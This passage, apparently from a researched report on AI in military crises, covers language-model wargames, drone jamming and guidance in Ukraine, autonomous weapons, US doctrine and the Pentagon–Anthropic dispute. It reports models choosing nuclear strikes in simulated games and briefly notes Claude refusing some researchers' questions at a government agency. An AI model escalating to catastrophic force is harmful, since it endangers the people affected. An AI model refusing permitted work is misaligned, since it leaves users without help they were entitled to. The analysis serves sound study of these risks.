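With the last instruction, there were also no nuclear attacks in ten games. Without it, countries averaged 0.08 nuclear actions each, or about six across ten games of eight countries. The result is encouraging, but by the formula used for Petrov's false alarm, it cannot rule out nuclear use in up to 26 per cent of games. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature. Their study shows that easy changes can make a large difference to one model's behaviour. It did not measure whether the countries achieved their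 aims, so a country that gave in to every demand would have scored very well.

Telling a model to think first can also make it more likely to launch a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models for the last move in a board game between a nuclear-armed country and a defenceless one, where launching guaranteed victory without retaliation. Even when its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs with an English prompt. Adding an instruction to think and write all its analysis in English raised this to 93 per cent.

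Touchent was mainly interested in the effect of language. In the Japanese version of the same game, without the added instruction, Claude Sonnet never launched when its side was winning. When the two sides were level, it launched 93 per cent of the time in English and 17 per cent in Japanese, but when it was losing, the rates were 97 and 90 per cent. To test whether the language of the prompt or of the reasoning mattered, Touchent told the model to reason in Japanese about an English prompt, and the winning side's launch rate fell from 93 to 37 per cent. When the model reasoned in English about a Japanese prompt, the rate was 80 per cent, which was not significantly lower than 93.

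Switching from English to another language did not always make a model less likely to launch. When playing the winning side, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 per cent of runs in English and 13 per cent in Japanese, but in every run in French and Portuguese. Five models, including GPT-5.2, showed no language effect, mostly because they launched in almost every run in any language. Each figure comes from about 30 runs of a game whose instructions told models to win and never mentioned civilians, so the percentages are a poor guide to behaviour outside it. But they show that two allied staffs could get different advice by asking the same model the same question in different languages.

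### Do the games measure crises or models?

Payne hopes that games between models could help researchers study deterrence and alliances, provided they first establish where models do and do not reason like people. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, consider this a category error. They see wargames as a way to study human judgement under pressure, so they argue that a game without people provides data about language models but little evidence of how human leaders would behave.

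They also find it unsurprising that models escalate. Published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, and they express their doubts in private, where models can't learn from them. This explanation is plausible, and Touchent's results fit it, because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses on the victims. But neither study examined the models' training data. Panda and Reddie also describe Payne as suggesting that RLHF makes models escalate, but the paper's hypothesis is that RLHF restrains them.

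The evidence so far supports Panda and Reddie's position on human crises. Of these experiments, only Lamparth and colleagues' study had people and models play the same game, and the newer models resembled the experts less than the oldest did. Payne's own caveats also support that position. Payne notes that twenty-one games are too few for firm statistics, that the scenarios cover only a small part of what could happen, and that newer versions would soon replace the models, as they now have.

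The results matter even if the objection is right, because a military that uses a language model needs to know how the model behaves. But no single experiment can establish that, as the results for GPT-5.2 in three studies show.

| Study | Situation | GPT-5.2's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question about a crisis | Nuclear use in under 2% of responses |
| Payne, open-ended | Up to 40 turns against another model | Tactical nuclear level in 17% of games |
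| Payne, with a deadline | 12 to 20 turns, then the leader wins | Tactical nuclear level in 100% of games |
| Touchent | Last move, with no possible retaliation | Launch in 93–100% of runs |

### What the results imply for advice

When a model advises, a person still decides, so automation bias is part of the danger. The advice can also change each time someone asks. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, all five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who asked the same question might therefore take very different advice to their commander, and neither would know unless they compared answers.

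Lowering the temperature would make the answers more consistent, but not necessarily better. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios and recommended nuclear use most often. Consistent answers could even mislead an officer by hiding disagreement between runs, which is a useful sign that the model has no firm basis for its recommendation. It might be better to ask the model several times at a normal temperature and show the commander all the answers.

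Panda and Reddie suggest that models could also help human players think through an opponent's likely responses. But if a model overestimates how readily North Korea would threaten nuclear war, its user may prepare for an attack that nobody is planning, and North Korea could mistake those preparations for a threat. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponents' aggression, while Gemini tended to overestimate it.

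### What the results imply for command

Payne writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of those decisions. The findings matter more for lesser decisions that a government might one day delegate, such as whether a fleet of drones should respond to an attack. None of these experiments tested that kind of delegation directly. The models chose from a written list once per turn and never controlled forces in real time.

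With no person to reject a bad choice, even a rare one becomes likely over time. To keep the chance of at least one disastrous choice in 31 decisions below 1 per cent, a model could make such a choice no more than about once in 3,100 decisions. Showing this with the usual 95 per cent confidence would take about 9,200 test decisions without a failure. Language models can answer that many questions quickly, but it would be harder to make the tests resemble the crisis closely enough. GPT-5.2's results show how much a model's choices can depend on a detail such as a deadline.

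The opponent can also affect how far a game escalates. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about keeping allies, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Against Claude in the same scenario, the game escalated to a nuclear attack on a military base in the enemy's homeland and ended after 19 turns. Claude playing itself in a different scenario reached nuclear use on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. These are single games, but they illustrate Altmann and Sauer's concern that neither side can test its software against the enemy's. A government that tested its system against a copy of itself could see 40 turns without a nuclear attack and learn almost nothing about how the system would behave against a rival's.

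## Ukraine: drone operators as a scarce resource and a target

Ukraine and Russia test their weapons' software against each other every day, while a government at peace can test its own only against its own forces or an imagined enemy. The most common attack weapon on both sides is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap aircraft that its operator steers using video from its camera. Both countries have been raising production into the millions per year, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Herald Business' *Future wars will be fought between AI-powered autonomous drones* reports Mykhailo Fedorov's claim that drones cause about 95 per cent of Russian casualties at the front. Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until July 2026, has long campaigned for drones, so his figure may be too high. An ordinary FPV drone needs a trained operator and a working link to that operator, and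 both armies attack the operators and the links.

### How jamming breaks the link

The drone sends video to its operator, who sends back steering commands by radio. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies. If the noise drowns out the commands or the video, the operator loses control and the drone usually misses or crashes.

This is most likely to happen just before the drone reaches its target. In open air, radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so the ratio of jamming to command signal at the drone is roughly

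$$\frac{J}{S} = \frac{P_J}{P_S}\left(\frac{d_S}{d_J}\right)^2$$

where $P_J$ and $P_S$ are the power of the jammer and of the operator's transmitter, and $d_J$ and $d_S$ are their distances from the drone. Suppose that the target is a vehicle 10 kilometres from the operator, carrying a jammer as powerful as the operator's transmitter. Halfway there, the two signals are equally strong. When the drone is 500 metres from the vehicle, the jamming is 361 times as strong as the commands. Hills and buildings may also block the operator's signal as the drone descends.

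Operators can switch to a frequency that the jammer doesn't cover. The enemy can respond with a jammer that covers more frequencies, though this spreads its power more thinly. If it covers ten times as many with the same total power, the ratio at 500 metres falls from 361 to 36, which still leaves the operator without control. A new frequency therefore helps mainly until the enemy finds it. RBC-Ukraine reports that Brave1, Ukraine's state-backed defence technology cluster, held a demonstration where manufacturers showed modular FPV drones whose frequencies crews can change.

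Another answer is to replace the radio with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. Nobody can jam the cable, and it gives off no radio signal an enemy could trace. But it adds weight, can snag or break, and limits how far the drone can fly. In April 2026, StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) put the share of drones using fibre at 32 per cent for Ukraine and 24 per cent for Russia. Such figures are hard to check, but if they are roughly right, most drones still depended on radio or software.

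### Automatic guidance in the last stretch

Terminal guidance lets software finish the attack. The operator finds a target and marks it on the screen, and software on the drone then tracks it through the camera and steers towards it. If jamming cuts the link to the operator, the drone keeps flying towards the target, according to UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency relaying an August 2026 report by Business Insider.

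A person is still in the loop, because the drone attacks only what the operator has marked. But once the link is lost, the operator cannot call off the attack if a civilian appears. At 100 kilometres an hour, the last 500 metres take 18 seconds, so in most attacks the operator loses control only briefly.

Automatic guidance went from doubtful to common in about a year. In July 2024, a Ukrainian official named jamming as the main reason drones missed. By then jammers, once reserved for the most valuable equipment, were becoming common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles. In March 2025, the commander of a Ukrainian National Guard drone unit, identified only as Michael, said his tests of automatic guidance had been inconclusive because the target had to stand out clearly from its background (Euromaidan Press, 2025, relaying Forbes). *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* (Velhan)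 reports that by that November, Ukrainian units were using a module called TFL-1 that took over for the last 400 to 500 metres. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Reuters, 2025), a pilot who had hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away said that without the added guidance "we simply could not hit it".

The website Trench Art dates large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 on FPV drones and to 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. Ukraine's defence ministry says AI-guided strikes increased tenfold during 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. Press accounts of this claim give no starting number, and a rise from 100 strikes to 1,000 would matter much less than one from 10,000 to 100,000.

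Jamming works poorly against a drone that no longer needs its link, so defenders have to hide, deceive the software or destroy the drone. Decoys are an obvious way to deceive the software, since it recognises targets by sight. Ukraine has also turned to interceptor drones, and by late April its army had received twice as many in 2026 as in all of 2025, according to LB.ua's *Міноборони протестувало нове покоління FPV-дронів* (2026). Some of these interceptors also use automatic guidance. In terms of Richardson's model, each side is reacting strongly to the other, but a count of drones would miss much of this reaction because it consists of changes to software and frequencies.

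### How much guidance improves the hit rate

The figures come from people with different interests and do not all measure the same thing.

| Hit rate | Who gave it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30–50% for most FPV units, as low as 10% for new pilots | Ukrainian official, July 2024 | Estimate, without automatic guidance |
| About 80% | The same official | Prediction for AI-operated drones |
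| 80% | Developers, reported in March 2025 | Manufacturers' claim, which Michael disputed |
| At least two hits in three attempts, by six of seven firms | Defence ministry and Brave1, September 2026 | Trial on a test range |

The trial described in LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) is the best evidence because every firm faced the same task. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from more than 500 metres away and hit it after the pilot had taken both hands off the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass.

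If a module hits with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of passing is

$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

If all seven modules hit half the time, each would have a 50 per cent chance of passing, and the chance of six or more passing would be only 6 per cent. If all seven hit 80 per cent of the time, the chance of six or more passing would be 84 per cent. The result therefore suggests that most of these modules hit more than half the time under test conditions, and it is consistent with the 80 per cent claim.

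It does not establish an 80 per cent hit rate in battle. The LB.ua account mentions no jamming, decoys or enemy fire, and the flight was only two kilometres. The indistinct targets Michael complained about are also a bigger problem at the front, where soldiers hide their vehicles. Drones that crash or get lost before reaching the target area lower the real rate too, because the guidance starts only 500 metres from the target. In a separate ministry test in April 2026, new FPV drones from eight manufacturers flew up to 25 kilometres and hit targets under several kinds of jamming, but only some completed every task.

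### Hunting the crews

Digi24's *„Viespile” și „Bondarii” ucigași care au speriat Kremlinul*, citing the New York Times, describes a Ukrainian attack on a Russian drone crew. A surveillance drone had spotted the crew moving into abandoned warehouses near Borysivka, by the Russian border. One Ukrainian pilot attacked twice with ordinary drones, but Russian jamming stopped both. Another pilot, called Lipa, then flew a Bumblebee, a drone made by a company owned by former Google head Eric Schmidt. He selected the target and pressed a button. His link to the drone failed during the approach, but the drone continued and hit the building.

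Nobody established whether the attack hit any soldiers, but Lipa still considered it useful because the crew would now have to move. Russia hunts Ukrainian crews too, and its specialist drone unit, Rubikon, has become known for it. Experienced pilots are harder to replace than drones, which an army can replace from the next delivery. The official's 2024 figures give a rough idea of how much experience matters. A new pilot with a 10 per cent hit rate uses an average of ten drones for every hit, while a unit with a 40 per cent rate uses two and a half.

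Crews can protect themselves by moving back from the front. The Hornet, a fixed-wing attack drone, connects to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal, so the operator can be far from the drone. But steep dives and sharp turns can break the satellite connection, and the drone then relies on automatic guidance to finish the attack. Moving crews out of danger can therefore create a need to take them out of the last part of the decision loop.

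### Are operators becoming more or less valuable?

If automatic guidance raised everyone's hit rate to 80 per cent, an experienced unit that used to hit 40 per cent of its targets would score twice as many hits from the same number of flights, and a new pilot who used to hit 10 per cent would score eight times as many. The software would therefore help beginners most and reduce the advantage of the skilled pilots whom both armies find hard to replace.

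AI guidance saves operators' effort more than money. FPV prices vary, but if a drone costs $500 and guidance adds $300 while raising the hit rate from 40 to 80 per cent, the cost per hit falls by a fifth, from $1,250 to $1,000, and the operator flies half as many missions for each hit.

Terminal guidance alone does little to help one person fly several drones at once. On a 20-kilometre flight, it takes over only for the last 500 metres, and the operator has to steer the rest. A drone that also navigates by itself, as some Ukrainian systems can by comparing camera images with stored satellite maps, frees more of the operator's time. A Hornet has a range of 150 kilometres and cruises at 99 kilometres an hour, according to StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2026), so a flight to its full range takes about 91 minutes. If the operator spends only five of those minutes on the drone, to confirm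 the target, one person could in theory handle 18 drones launched at regular intervals.

Actual ratios are probably much lower. UNIAN reports that Ukraine hopes to have one person control many systems, and Digi24 reports that manufacturers have written software for flying several drones together, but neither gives a ratio achieved in combat. Drones in a coordinated attack reach their targets at about the same time. If 18 of them need a decision within one minute, the operator has about three seconds for each, and must either approve targets without properly looking or let the software choose. A shortage of operators can therefore weaken human control even if nobody decides to give it up.

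An operator who supervises 18 drones is also a better target than one who flies a single drone. Killing that person stops all 18, unless somebody else can take over or the drones can continue alone. Automation may reduce the number of operators an army needs while making each one more valuable to the army and more worth targeting for its enemy. An army can limit the damage by spreading control over several sites or by giving the drones more autonomy.

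As automation improves, operators need less skill in steering and more in choosing targets, spotting decoys and planning routes. In mid-2025, the Institute for the Study of War found in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that machine-vision drones still relied on operators to identify targets and on people to retrain the software for new surroundings. Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that the software compares camera images with stored examples but does not understand the situation as an operator does.

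However, operators may find it harder to check the machine. In October 2026, Radio Svoboda quoted someone enthusiastic about a system that marks targets a kilometre away, which its user might not even see. An operator who can't see the target can't judge whether the software is right, much like a Patriot crew looking at a symbol on a screen.

### RAND's experiment with robotic combat vehicles

RAND found the weakness of remote control in a wargame before Russia's full-scale invasion. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore et al., 2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game in which a company of US troops fights Russian forces. In the first of two games, people operated the American robotic combat vehicles remotely. In the second, the vehicles were fully autonomous, and AI also gave the American side a better picture of the battlefield.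 The rules included jamming and other countermeasures.

The remotely operated vehicles had clear disadvantages compared with both crewed and autonomous ones, which the Russian side easily exploited. The Americans used the robotic vehicles as armed scouts, and often openly as bait. The Russians could also disable the remotely operated vehicles by knocking out the crewed vehicles that controlled them (Keller 2021, *Armored combat vehicles experts seek to determine if expensive unmanned tanks*). Both armies in Ukraine hunt drone crews for the same reason.

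The game gives much weaker support for full autonomy. An Army article on DVIDS, the US military's media service, calls the outcome close to a foregone conclusion, because in the second game the autonomous vehicles "never failed to do what the players wanted". They could also find and attack targets without human help, which the Army did not yet plan to allow. The second game therefore assumed that the main problem with autonomy had been solved. Tarraf and colleagues presented the games mainly as a way to bring soldiers and engineers together to work out what such vehicles should be able to do, and two games may be enough for that.

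### How much full autonomy is in use

Autonomous weapons have failed in real use. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators directed the drone at the station and that it selected a target by itself in the last part of the flight. Its software had reportedly been trained to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get around a nearby building and never reached them. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

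The evidence of autonomy comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, but it is fairly strong. Meduza (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that none of the roughly six drones in the group transmitted radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside, with unencrypted terrain images and code showing what the drones should attack. American reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, though their article did not show the one that killed the three civilians. If the findings are right, people chose the petrol station, but software chose the exact target and nobody could intervene. That would make the Molniya an autonomous weapon, unlike an FPV drone that follows a target its operator has marked.

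The number of such drones Russia uses is less clear. Ukraine says that Russia began testing them over Zaporizhzhia in May. On 3 July, DSnews.ua quoted a Ukrainian radio specialist known as Flash as saying that Russia was already using them there on a mass scale. In August, The New York Times still called the system experimental. Either description could fit several waves of drones.

Ukraine is testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, Fedorov said in July. Meduza noted in August that nobody had reported any deaths from these tests. Soldiers from Ukraine's Khartiia brigade have said the Bumblebee can work with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's October 2026 interview with a guidance developer.

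Sources disagree about the operator's role in choosing the Hornet drone's targets. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* that the drone can select a target independently once it is over Russian-held territory. StrategyPage says the operator confirms which targets are real. Both accounts could be true if the drone has more than one setting.

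In most attacks, a person still chooses the target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that AI-enabled systems typically did not find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves. In August 2026 Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat experience for a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that every system on the battlefield still had a human in the loop to a significant degree. The Molniya is an apparent exception, but most of the other evidence supports his description. As of October 2026, both sides are testing full autonomy or using it in a limited way, while automatic guidance towards a target that a person has chosen is common. Ukraine's reported tenfold increase concerns this guidance, not target selection by drones.

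Amy McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will completely push aside human targeting. Jamming and attacks on drone crews create such incentives because both put the side that relies more on operators at a disadvantage. Ukraine's defence ministry says that people will continue to decide on the use of force. There are also practical reasons to keep humans in control. An expert interviewed by UNN warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could go wrong and endanger friendly troops or civilians. Some Ukrainian commanders consider talk of robotic warfare detached from the reality of the trenches, according to Dnes.bg's account of a New York Times profile of Fedorov.

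### From a war to a crisis

Other governments are looking to Ukraine for lessons, including the United States, which is building up its own uncrewed forces. Many of these lessons apply poorly to a crisis, because Russia and Ukraine have already decided to fight. A mistaken attack on a lorry near the front adds one more loss to their long war, but a similar mistake between two navies that have not yet fired on each other could start a war.

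Autonomous weapons would also make more mistakes of this kind in a crisis than in a war, even with equally good software. Suppose the software attacks 95 per cent of the military vehicles it detects and mistakenly attacks 5 per cent of the civilian ones. Near the front, where 95 of every 100 vehicles might be military, about one attack in 360 would hit a civilian vehicle. In a border area before a war, where perhaps only five in 100 are military, half of the attacks would. The Patriot batteries of 2003 had a similar problem because the sky was full of friendly aircraft.

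Combat also gives both armies information they lack before a war. Ukraine buys drones largely based on battlefield results and recovers Russian ones with their software inside. Before a war, neither side knows exactly which frequencies the other will jam or how the other's software will behave. A high hit rate against an enemy whose habits the designers have studied for years may therefore be a poor guide to how a drone will perform on the first day against a new one.

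The war gives little reason to believe Fedorov's May 2026 claim that autonomous weapons are "the new nuclear weapons" and will protect the countries that possess them. Neither country's drones have stopped the other from attacking, and a weapon that a rival can copy cheaply gives no lasting advantage. Russia built its autonomous drone around a civilian Nvidia computer that costs several hundred dollars, although Nvidia says it does not sell the computer in Russia.

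In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with drones that it had hidden in lorries and brought close to the bases. By its own count, it hit 41 aircraft. It said that some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route. Ukraine was then in the fourth year of full-scale war, but in a crisis that had not yet become a war, a similar threat to parked bombers would create the same temptation to strike first that multiple-warhead missiles did.

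## The United States in 2026: doctrine, command and the argument from speed

Ukraine and Russia automate the last part of a drone's flight mainly because jamming cuts the drone off from its operator. American planners have another reason to consider fully autonomous weapons: a rival's machines may act too fast for human operators to keep up. This argument from speed entered US targeting doctrine in 2026. Its effect on American weapons depends partly on an older policy that the Pentagon is now supposed to rewrite.

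### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, is mainly a safeguard against accidents. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It is meant to make failures that could cause "unintended engagements" rarer and less harmful. The directive's list of possible causes, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, includes human error, faulty code, poor communications and enemy cyberattacks.

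Designers must build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials review each weapon before development and again before deployment unless it is exempt, as Garamone (2023) explains in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*. The exemptions in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) include supervised weapons, such as the Phalanx gun, that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. The Pentagon can also waive the reviews, but the U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the defence secretary to give notice when it does.

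The directive sets a procedure more than a limit. It does not require a human in the loop. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that it also does not "prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). If the reviewers agree, a commander might be exercising an appropriate level of judgement by choosing when and where to launch a drone that then picks its own targets. This flexibility makes some sense, since a gun that shoots down missiles needs less supervision than a drone over a town.

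The directive has gaps too. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that it has no specific rules for using and testing AI. A decision-support system such as Maven can shape thousands of attacks without being an autonomous weapon. People also disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the directive's definitions need only an update.

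### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets. The document is unclassified but unpublished, and Bloomberg revealed it in a report carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future describes a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

This would move people from in the loop to on the loop, which changes what happens when an operator does nothing. A weapon that needs approval won't attack if its operator is distracted or doubtful, but a weapon that is only monitored will attack unless the operator steps in.

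The chapter also suggests that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". But it acknowledges that relying on AI alone creates serious moral and legal problems, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines without providing them. An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting warns that automation is no replacement for human thinking.

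A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The statement and the doctrine can both be true, because the statement describes the present and the doctrine describes a possible future. But US warships already carry guns that can fire by themselves, so the statement is accurate only if shooting down an incoming missile doesn't count as a "critical" operational decision.

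The doctrine sets out the kind of war officers should prepare for, but it does not approve any weapon. A new autonomous weapon would still have to go through the directive's reviews.

### The June memorandum and the Senate's rules

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). In it, he gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no update seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 version apparently still applies.

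The memorandum hints at what a new version might allow. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A person on the loop would satisfy this definition, so the Pentagon could drop human approval for many weapons without contradicting it. The memorandum also asserts that America's competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight, but offers no evidence.

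Trump also ordered agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions lasting up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring interprets this order as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

Five days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that included rules for autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee would write the directive's review process into law and try to define "appropriate" human judgement. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its attack, and take manual control if it fails. The weapon would have to record how it selected targets,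 and the Pentagon would have to collect data on failures and near misses.

These rules would be easy to apply to a Phalanx gun, whose crew is nearby, but hard to apply to a drone that has lost its radio link, because nobody can take manual control of it. Officials could interpret them as banning drones designed to choose targets beyond radio contact, or as allowing such drones if they carry a timer that ends the attack. The records could help a government show what went wrong after an incident like the Minab strike.

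The committee's draft would allow autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology. The Republican majority accepted rules that came mostly from a Democratic bill. The draft would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand also wanted to ban its use in choosing nuclear targets, but the committee left that out. These rules will bind the Pentagon only if both houses pass them and the bill becomes law.

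Even good rules need people to apply them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's guidelines for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage. But the office that teaches the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts, which suggests the problem is wider. The Senate's rules would give the Pentagon's independent testing office more work, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

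### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon was already trying to buy large numbers of uncrewed weapons before 2026. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. The programme fell short of that number. Hicks presented it as an answer to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people, not to the speed of Chinese weapons.

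In summer 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed systems and defences against them (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he went further and announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon is to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December and choose a commander by 7 January 2027. The command is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

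Accounts differ on whether creating the new combatant command requires legislation. Vincent reports that it does. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create the command under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, but the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need new legislation. The Senate would also have to confirm the commander. The memo says the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act. Without legislation, the command might exist but control little money of its own.

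The Senate committee's draft bill would create a similar command with its own budget line but more limited purchasing powers. In October only the Senate version included this provision, and it was unclear whether the final bill would.

The command's approved mission is to build and sustain affordable "unmanned capabilities", which include drones that a pilot controls throughout, so despite its name it would not necessarily take people out of decisions to fire. The memo also tells the armed services to set up careers in robotics, so the Pentagon evidently expects to need many operators and technicians. The Army's plans bear more directly on who decides, because it wants to speed up work on autonomous combat vehicles and autonomous "fires" (the military term for artillery and missile attacks) and to field them by fiscal year 2028.

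The command could affect an arms race even if all its weapons have human operators. An organisation with its own budget, careers and suppliers has reasons to ask for more drones whatever China does. In Richardson's model, this would raise $g$, the constant that represents a country's tendency to arm even against an unarmed rival.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon has also argued with one of its suppliers, Anthropic, about who should set the limits on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Anthropic was asking for a stricter limit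 than the one in Directive 3000.09, which allows autonomous weapons that pass review.

When talks failed, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws on 3 March 2026. This let the Pentagon bar its contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work. Anthropic sued, and the courts reached different conclusions.

| | California district court, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
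|---|---|---|
| Result | Anthropic won | The Pentagon won, two votes to one |
| Must the supplier have hostile intent? | Yes, under the first law | No, under the second law |
| Was it punishment for Anthropic's public statements? | Yes | No, it followed from a refused contract term |

The Pentagon's best argument is that AI must be reliable in battle. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that officials feared people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The appeals court found this fear reasonable because Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. The dissenting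 judge thought the second law also required malicious intent.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would put American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

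The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products. On 20 November, Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, made a slightly narrower claim, saying that it did not use Claude for "war activities" or for anything Anthropic refused to do. He also describes the restrictions more broadly than Anthropic does, complaining in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) that the company's terms prohibit battlefield management and weapons development. If he is right, the dispute also covers decision-support systems that leave the decision to a person.

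Both sides worry about losing control of a weapon. Soldiers can't depend on software that may refuse an order in battle, but software that obeys and misidentifies the target is also dangerous. A supplier's refusal does little to slow an arms race, though, as long as the Pentagon can buy a similar model from a competitor. Trump's memorandum tells the Pentagon to bring in models from several companies.

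### Does speed require removing the operator?

Horowitz examined the argument from speed in *When Speed Kills* (2019), before he joined the Pentagon. He argued that a state that fears losing to faster weapons has reason to automate its own. But automation also reduces commanders' control, and they have little use for a weapon that may not do what they want. How much pressure rivals' speed creates therefore depends on the task.

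One way to judge the pressure to replace human operators is by the share of the available time they take up. Suppose approval to fire takes 30 seconds. For a cruise missile with a 15-minute flight, removing that step would shorten the attack by only about 3 per cent. But if a warship detects an incoming missile 30 seconds before impact, waiting for approval would use up all the time it has to respond.

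On this reasoning, speed justifies automatic fire in close defence, and navies accepted that decades ago. Speed is a much weaker reason to automate attacks on distant ships or buildings. Speeding up other parts of the decision loop may also help, because if software cuts the time needed to detect and identify a missile from 40 seconds to 20, the operator has 20 more seconds to think.

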